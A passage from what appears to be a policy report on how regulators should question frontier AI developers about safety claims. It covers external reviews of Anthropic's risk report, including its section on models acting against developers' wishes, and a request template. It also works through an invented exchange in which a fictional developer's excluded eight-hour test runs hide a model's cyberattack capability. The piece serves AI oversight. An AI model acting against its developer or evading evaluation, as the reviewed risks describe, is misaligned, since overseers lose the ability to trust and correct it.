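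The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

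The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the qualifier. The usual reason for redaction does not obviously apply, because competitors would have learned very little from an admission that the true figure might exceed two. The public learned of the private wording nearly three months later, and only because an outsider had read both versions.

### Reviews by invitation

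All these exchanges depended on the developer's consent, and the terms varied. METR had 11 weeks of data and interviews for one section of the August report. It saw only the internal report when reviewing another section, on the risk that models act against their developer's wishes. In that review, published on 20 October 2026 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future.

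In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). But developers can decline such requests without penalty or explanation.

Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review and its October review. It did not use the veto, but it had one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review reworded to reveal less about training. A veto of that review would have been hard to hide, since METR was free to say throughout that it was carrying out the review. A veto right is more likely to lead reviewers to soften a criticism in advance, which outsiders cannot see. METR wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future. In the November assessment, METR had sole control of its conclusions but could publish less of its evidence.

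Anthropic chose its reviewer as well. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. It has a reason to be lenient, because it needs their goodwill to be invited back. Its blunt verdict in May is evidence against leniency, and Anthropic gave it far more access three months later. A developer could still respond to another blunt verdict by choosing another reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have ordered an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

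METR also has no power to approve or block a release. In May it found, much as the NRC had with Oklo, that the evidence did not establish the conclusion, but Opus 4.6 was already on the market and stayed there. Withdrawing it would have made little sense, since METR believed on other grounds that the model was safe enough. But those grounds included the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research since its release, evidence that a regulator deciding before release would not have had.

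## How should a request to a frontier AI developer be written?

METR got useful answers from Anthropic because it knew what to ask for and Anthropic was willing to reply. A regulator cannot count on a developer being willing, so it should word each request in a way that lets anyone recognise a vague answer. The template below does this in eight parts.

| Part of the request | Wording |
|---|---|
| One claim | "In [document, version, date], you say that [claim]." |
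| Definitions | "In this request, [term] means [definition]." |
| Version | "Answer for [build], released on [date], with safeguards [on or off]." |
| Raw evidence | "List every test run that bears on this claim, including any you abandoned or excluded. Attach the code that scored them." |
| Sample | "We will choose [number] runs from your list. Send their complete logs within [number] working days." |
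| Counter-evidence | "Give the strongest evidence you have against the claim. If you have none, describe how you looked." |
| Responsible officer | "Name the person who checked this answer and the people who gave them the facts." |
| Closure | "We will close this question when [test]. If [item] is missing, we will assume [unfavourable value]." |

### The evidence for each part

In its issue papers, the FAA limits each question to one claim, so a missing answer is obvious. If a regulator asks in a single question whether a developer's tests and safeguards are adequate, it will probably get a long answer about whichever is stronger.

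A regulator should use the developer's definition of a term if there is a clear one, so that the developer can't reply that it never made the claim being questioned. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to choose their own meaning for "severe harm", which may not be what DeepMind meant. The regulator should also ask how the developer chose any threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists this among the things developers should explain, and notes that DeepMind called some thresholds in its safety case "somewhat arbitrary".

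A request should specify the version of the test or document it refers to. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the organisation ARC Prize ran its test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software around it and 99.9% with OpenAI's. If a regulator asked only for "the model's score", the developer could truthfully give either. OpenAI also revised five published figures after the launch. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, has a change log, so a request should say which version of a system card it quotes.

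A request should also specify whether the model's safeguards are to be on or off during testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the model performs with them on.

The case for requesting raw evidence is also strong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the code and data behind their safety tests along with the results. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes the script that runs the tests. Records can also reveal things that nobody at the company knows, as when Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in while gathering files for METR. The case for letting the regulator choose the sample rests mainly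 on theory, such as Glazer and Rubinstein's work on persuasion.

Asking for counter-evidence is less reliable, because a developer can say it has none. As a partial check, Barrett and colleagues suggest asking the developer which parts of its case are weakest, and having reviewers form their own opinion before they read its answer. If the reviewers have found a serious weakness and the developer mentions only a trivial one, the developer has either missed the serious weakness or avoided mentioning it.

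Naming a responsible officer is the most debatable part of the template. Barrett and colleagues want the organisation, rather than named employees, to be the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. A named officer might also become a scapegoat. But Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about its training, apparently because the people completing the checklist had been misinformed. With names, METR would have known whom to interview. A reasonable compromise is for the company to remain the author and pay any penalty, while the officer confirms only who supplied the facts and what checks they made.

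EU rules require documents sent to the European Commission to carry a qualified electronic signature, which only a person can give. But that person may be a lawyer who has never used the model.

The request should state the conditions for closing each question, so that neither side can change them after seeing the results. The regulator should also be able to reopen a closed question. The European Commission can reopen fine proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. A regulator could reopen questions on the same grounds.

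### An invented exchange in three rounds

The developer, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. Larkfield has released a model called Lark 3. Under Larkfield's safety framework, a model crosses the threshold for autonomous cyberattacks if it takes over a simulated company network, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts. According to the system card, Lark 3 did so in 9% of attempts. The regulator can test models and demand documents, but Larkfield did not need its approval to release Lark 3.

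In the first round, the regulator sends the same short request to every developer that makes such a claim. It does not ask for logs yet, because it could not read the logs of every developer.

> Your system card for Lark 3 (version 1.0, 3 March) says that the model is below your threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. We use your safety framework's definition of that threshold. Please answer for the build released on 3 March, with its safeguards switched off.
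>
> 1. How many attempts did this build make at the test, and how many succeeded?
> 2. What is your strongest evidence that the model is above the threshold?
> 3. Who checked this answer, and who gave them the facts?
>
> We will close this question when your figures agree with your records and show a success rate below 20%. Please reply by 20 March.

Larkfield replies on the last day.

> Larkfield takes the safety of its models extremely seriously. We evaluated Lark 3 rigorously under our safety framework, drawing on internal and external expertise. These evaluations confirmed that the model remains below the relevant threshold. We continually review our methods as the science develops, and we look forward to a constructive dialogue.

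Any of Larkfield's competitors could send this answer after changing the names. The answer also repeats the claim instead of giving evidence for it. In round two, the regulator states the deficiency in the FDA's four-part format and asks for records.

> Your reply of 20 March repeats that Lark 3 is below the threshold, but does not give the number of attempts or successes, any evidence against the claim, or the name of the person who checked it. Without your records, we cannot tell whether the model lacks this ability or your tests failed to bring it out. By 10 April, please send: (1) a list of every attempt by the release build, with the date, time limit, software and result, including attempts you abandoned or excluded; (2) for each excluded attempt, the reason, who made the decision, and whether they had seen the result; (3) what you did to get the best performance from the model, including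 tools, instructions and extra training, and why you stopped; and (4) the name of the person who checked this answer. We will then choose 30 attempts, and you will have two working days to send their complete logs. We will count any attempt you excluded without a documented reason. We will close this question if the success rate, under the conditions described in your system card, is below 20%.

This time the answer has content.

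> The release build of Lark 3 made 240 attempts between 9 and 24 February. We excluded 40 because the test network became unstable. The model succeeded in 18 of the other 200 (9%). Dana Reyes, our head of evaluations, decided on the exclusions after seeing the results and has checked this answer. We used our standard software and gave the model no extra training. We stopped when new instructions no longer improved the score. We attach the full list.

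The regulator picks ten of the excluded attempts at random and 20 of the others. In the logs of those 20, every attempt ends after two hours, often while the model is still working. According to the system card, attempts lasted up to eight hours. In the list, only the 40 excluded attempts were allowed eight hours, and 14 of them (35%) succeeded. If the true success rate were 20%, the chance of 14 or more successes in 40 attempts would be about 2%.

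The regulator found the problem because it had asked for the time limit of each attempt. Adding the excluded attempts back to the total would not have exposed it, because 32 successes in 240 attempts is 13%, still well below the threshold. In round three, the regulator asks Larkfield about the mismatch.

> Your system card (version 1.0, 3 March) reports a success rate of 9% in attempts "lasting up to eight hours". Your records show that the 200 attempts behind this figure stopped after two hours. The only eight-hour attempts are the 40 you excluded, and 14 of them (35%) succeeded. You have not shown that an unstable network explains these successes, though it could explain a failure. By 1 May, please (1) send the test plan as it stood before testing began, including the time limit; (2) show from the logs which of the 14 successes depended on a network fault; and (3) say how you will correct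 the system card. We will leave out each success that you show depended on a network fault, and count the other eight-hour attempts. If the success rate is still 20% or more, we will record your claim as unsupported.

Larkfield would have to explain away eight of the 14 successes to get below 20%. It manages three.

> Our attached test plan of 2 February set an eight-hour limit. The system card wrongly combined the time limit of the long attempts with the results of the short ones. We will publish a correction by 8 May. A network fault helped the model in three of the 14 successes. The other 11 do not show that Lark 3 could take over a real company's network, because nobody was defending the test network.

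That leaves 11 successes in 37 attempts, or 30%. The true rate may be higher, since network faults may also have caused some of the failures. Larkfield's last sentence may be correct, but its threshold applies to the test network, which it chose. The point about real networks is a new claim, so the regulator should close this question and open a separate one for it.

The regulator now has three options:

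- It could accept the claim. This would have been right if Larkfield had shown that at least eight of the successes depended on faults.
- It could set conditions. Larkfield would treat Lark 3 as above the threshold, add the safeguards that its own framework then requires, and repeat the eight-hour test on each new build.
- It could evaluate the model directly, on a network that Larkfield has not seen. It could include defenders to test the new claim.

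Conditions are the best choice here, because people are already using the model and an evaluation would take time. The regulator can then evaluate Lark 3 if Larkfield wants to rely on its argument about real networks. In the EU, Larkfield could offer these conditions as binding commitments without waiting for an evaluation. The regulator's closing note should record the reasons for its decision and what would change it.

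> We closed this question on 12 May and found that the claim was not supported. The release build succeeded in 11 of 37 valid eight-hour attempts (30%). Larkfield has agreed to treat Lark 3 as above its threshold and to correct its system card. We will reopen this question if Larkfield supplies new test results or changes the model or its safeguards, or if we find that it gave us incomplete records.

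### Rules for the sequence

The regulator should ask every developer the same questions in round one so that it can compare their answers, as eSafety did with its six-monthly notices. It can publish these questions in advance, but it should not reveal its choice of logs, or any new test items, until the developer has committed to an answer.

Three rounds are enough for most questions. Most SEC reviews end after one or two letters, although Hitachi-GE needed much longer to replace its source term. No study has established the best number, so the limit of three is a judgement. After the third answer, the regulator should decide on the evidence it has and reopen the question only for new evidence, as the FAA does. If an answer reveals a new hazard, the regulator should open a new question with its own three rounds, so that developers don't gain by revealing problems late. The regulator can check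 simple facts, such as a build number, without using up a round, through something like the NRC's request for confirmation.

Deadlines should depend on the work involved. Ten working days is reasonable for existing records, while a new test may take weeks. The regulator should pause a deadline only if it is late itself or has agreed to a plan for new tests. European medicines companies took longer pauses once extensions became routine, even though they could not sell their products in the meantime. An AI developer with a model already on the market loses less by waiting, so the regulator should ask for temporary safeguards in exchange for a pause.

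The regulator should escalate when the same deficiency remains after two answers, or at once if the danger is immediate or a published statement conflicts with the developer's records. The round-three letter to Larkfield should therefore go to the chief executive as well as the head of evaluations. A supervisor should read every letter as a whole before it goes out. FDA managers are supposed to consider all the deficiencies in a device letter together and ask whether each request is still needed.

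After closing a question, the regulator should publish the request, the answers and its reasons, but keep test items secret while they are still in use. Kolt and colleagues offer a sensible way to decide who sees the rest. Only governments would see how a developer trains its models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own.

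Kolt and colleagues would also remove the developer's name from some damaging information before sharing it. This may make developers more candid about near misses, but it gives up the public pressure that seems to have improved companies' financial reporting. The regulator should name any developer that has misled the public, as Larkfield did in its system card. If part of an answer must stay secret, the published version should at least identify the kind of evidence withheld and the step of the argument that depends on it.

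### Models that change during the review

Certifying an aircraft design may take years, but AI developers can change a model within days. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a review of the model's biological risks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the review began. By contrast, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months.

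SecureBio found a weakness in time for OpenAI to correct it. Developers often protect a model in two ways, by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters around it. With the filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with full safeguards had already refused every request, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection. A regulator would also want to try new requests of the same kind.

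A fast review can work if the question is narrow and the reviewer already has a test for it, but it leaves little time to examine a whole safety argument. The European Commission can save time by keeping a standing list of independent experts and appointing them without a new selection procedure.

Regulators also need a way to carry answers forward. Evidence about one version of a model does not guarantee anything about the next, as Barrett and colleagues point out, but starting again with each update would be hopeless. For every new build, the regulator could send one standard question:

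> List every change to the model, its safeguards and its permitted uses since [build]. For each question we have closed, say whether your answer still holds, and give the test results that support this.

A developer that retests nothing will have no results to give, and the regulator can reopen the most important questions. The regulator should still check some answers that the developer says have not changed. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it decided that its safety assessment did not need updating.

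### Long answers and AI reviewers

Long answers used to take staff time to write. AI can now draft hundreds of fluent pages in minutes, tailored to the wording of each question, so neither length nor specific vocabulary shows that anyone has investigated. A regulator could limit explanations to two pages per question but accept any number of records. It could then rerun some of the attempts logged in those records to check whether the model performs about as well as the developer reported.

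AI is a poor judge of safety research, which limits how much it can help regulators read a flood of text. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%.

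Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. If AI reviewers do the same with safety cases, they may favour an answer that neatly covers every item over one with better evidence. However, the test did not involve safety cases, and it compared the models' judgements with human preferences rather than with how the research turned out.

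*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot weak research proposals. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but lowered the share of sound proposals the model recognised from 100% to 74.4%. Telling an AI reviewer to be stricter may therefore produce more objections to good answers as well as bad ones. Newer models may do better, and a regulator can check this by inserting known flaws into old safety cases and counting how many its software finds.

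For now, regulators should use AI for work a person can easily check. AI could match each part of an answer to the question, find passages copied from other submissions, or compare a system card with thousands of logs. In the Larkfield example, software could have found that all 200 counted attempts stopped after two hours. A person would still have to decide whether that mattered. If possible, the regulator should avoid using a developer's own model to review that developer's answers.

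Human reviewers also disagree, but discussion helps. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards, though the second figure includes only revised judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. A regulator could have two people judge each important answer separately before they discuss it.

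### Approval before release, or better reporting?

Larkfield lost nothing by its first answer, because Lark 3 was already on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for frontier AI, based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results, and the approval would specify how people could use the model.

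This would mean asking the questions earlier, while the developer can still change the model easily. It would also set the time limit for a test like Larkfield's before anyone had seen a result. *Certified Safe* argues that the plan is practical because few companies can afford to train such models, and those companies all follow similar steps.

The report supports its case with the FAA's safety record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure makes the FAA's record look better than it is, because it leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Regulators also need enough time for review. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 law requiring proof of drug safety gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If approval became automatic after a few weeks, a developer could give vague answers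 until the deadline passed.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges five difficulties with its plan. A developer might use an unapproved model internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments for testing each one. A threshold based on computing power may include harmless models, and the process could slow American innovation.

The lack of reliable experiments is the most serious of these problems. With poor tests, a regulator would often refuse safe models and approve dangerous ones. Internal use is nearly as difficult, since the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened during testing. Permission to train would help only if it came with rules for how the developer could test and use the model before release.

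Kolt and colleagues propose the milder approach of regular reporting to governments, voluntary at first if necessary. Developers would describe their training runs, test results, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors also worked, but they openly acknowledge that developers may submit inaccurate or incomplete reports and that governments may lack the staff to understand them. They suggest penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they report in good faith.

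Since then, the EU and California have made some reporting compulsory. Reports are a good source of questions for round one, but they do not replace the later rounds. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report on fixed dates or whenever a model reaches a certain level of ability. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, and a regulator can also require developers to report any major change between them.

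One of their objections also applies to the request template. If developers must hand over the results of their safety tests, some may avoid rigorous testing so that they have nothing bad to report. The template could make this worse because it includes a request for failed and excluded runs. Regulators can reduce the problem by making certain tests compulsory and treating a missing result as unfavourable.

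Kolt and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal liability arising from what they report. Its limits would need careful drafting. It could protect Larkfield from being sued merely for disclosing the 14 successes, while leaving the company liable for the false statement in its system card and for any harm Lark 3 caused.
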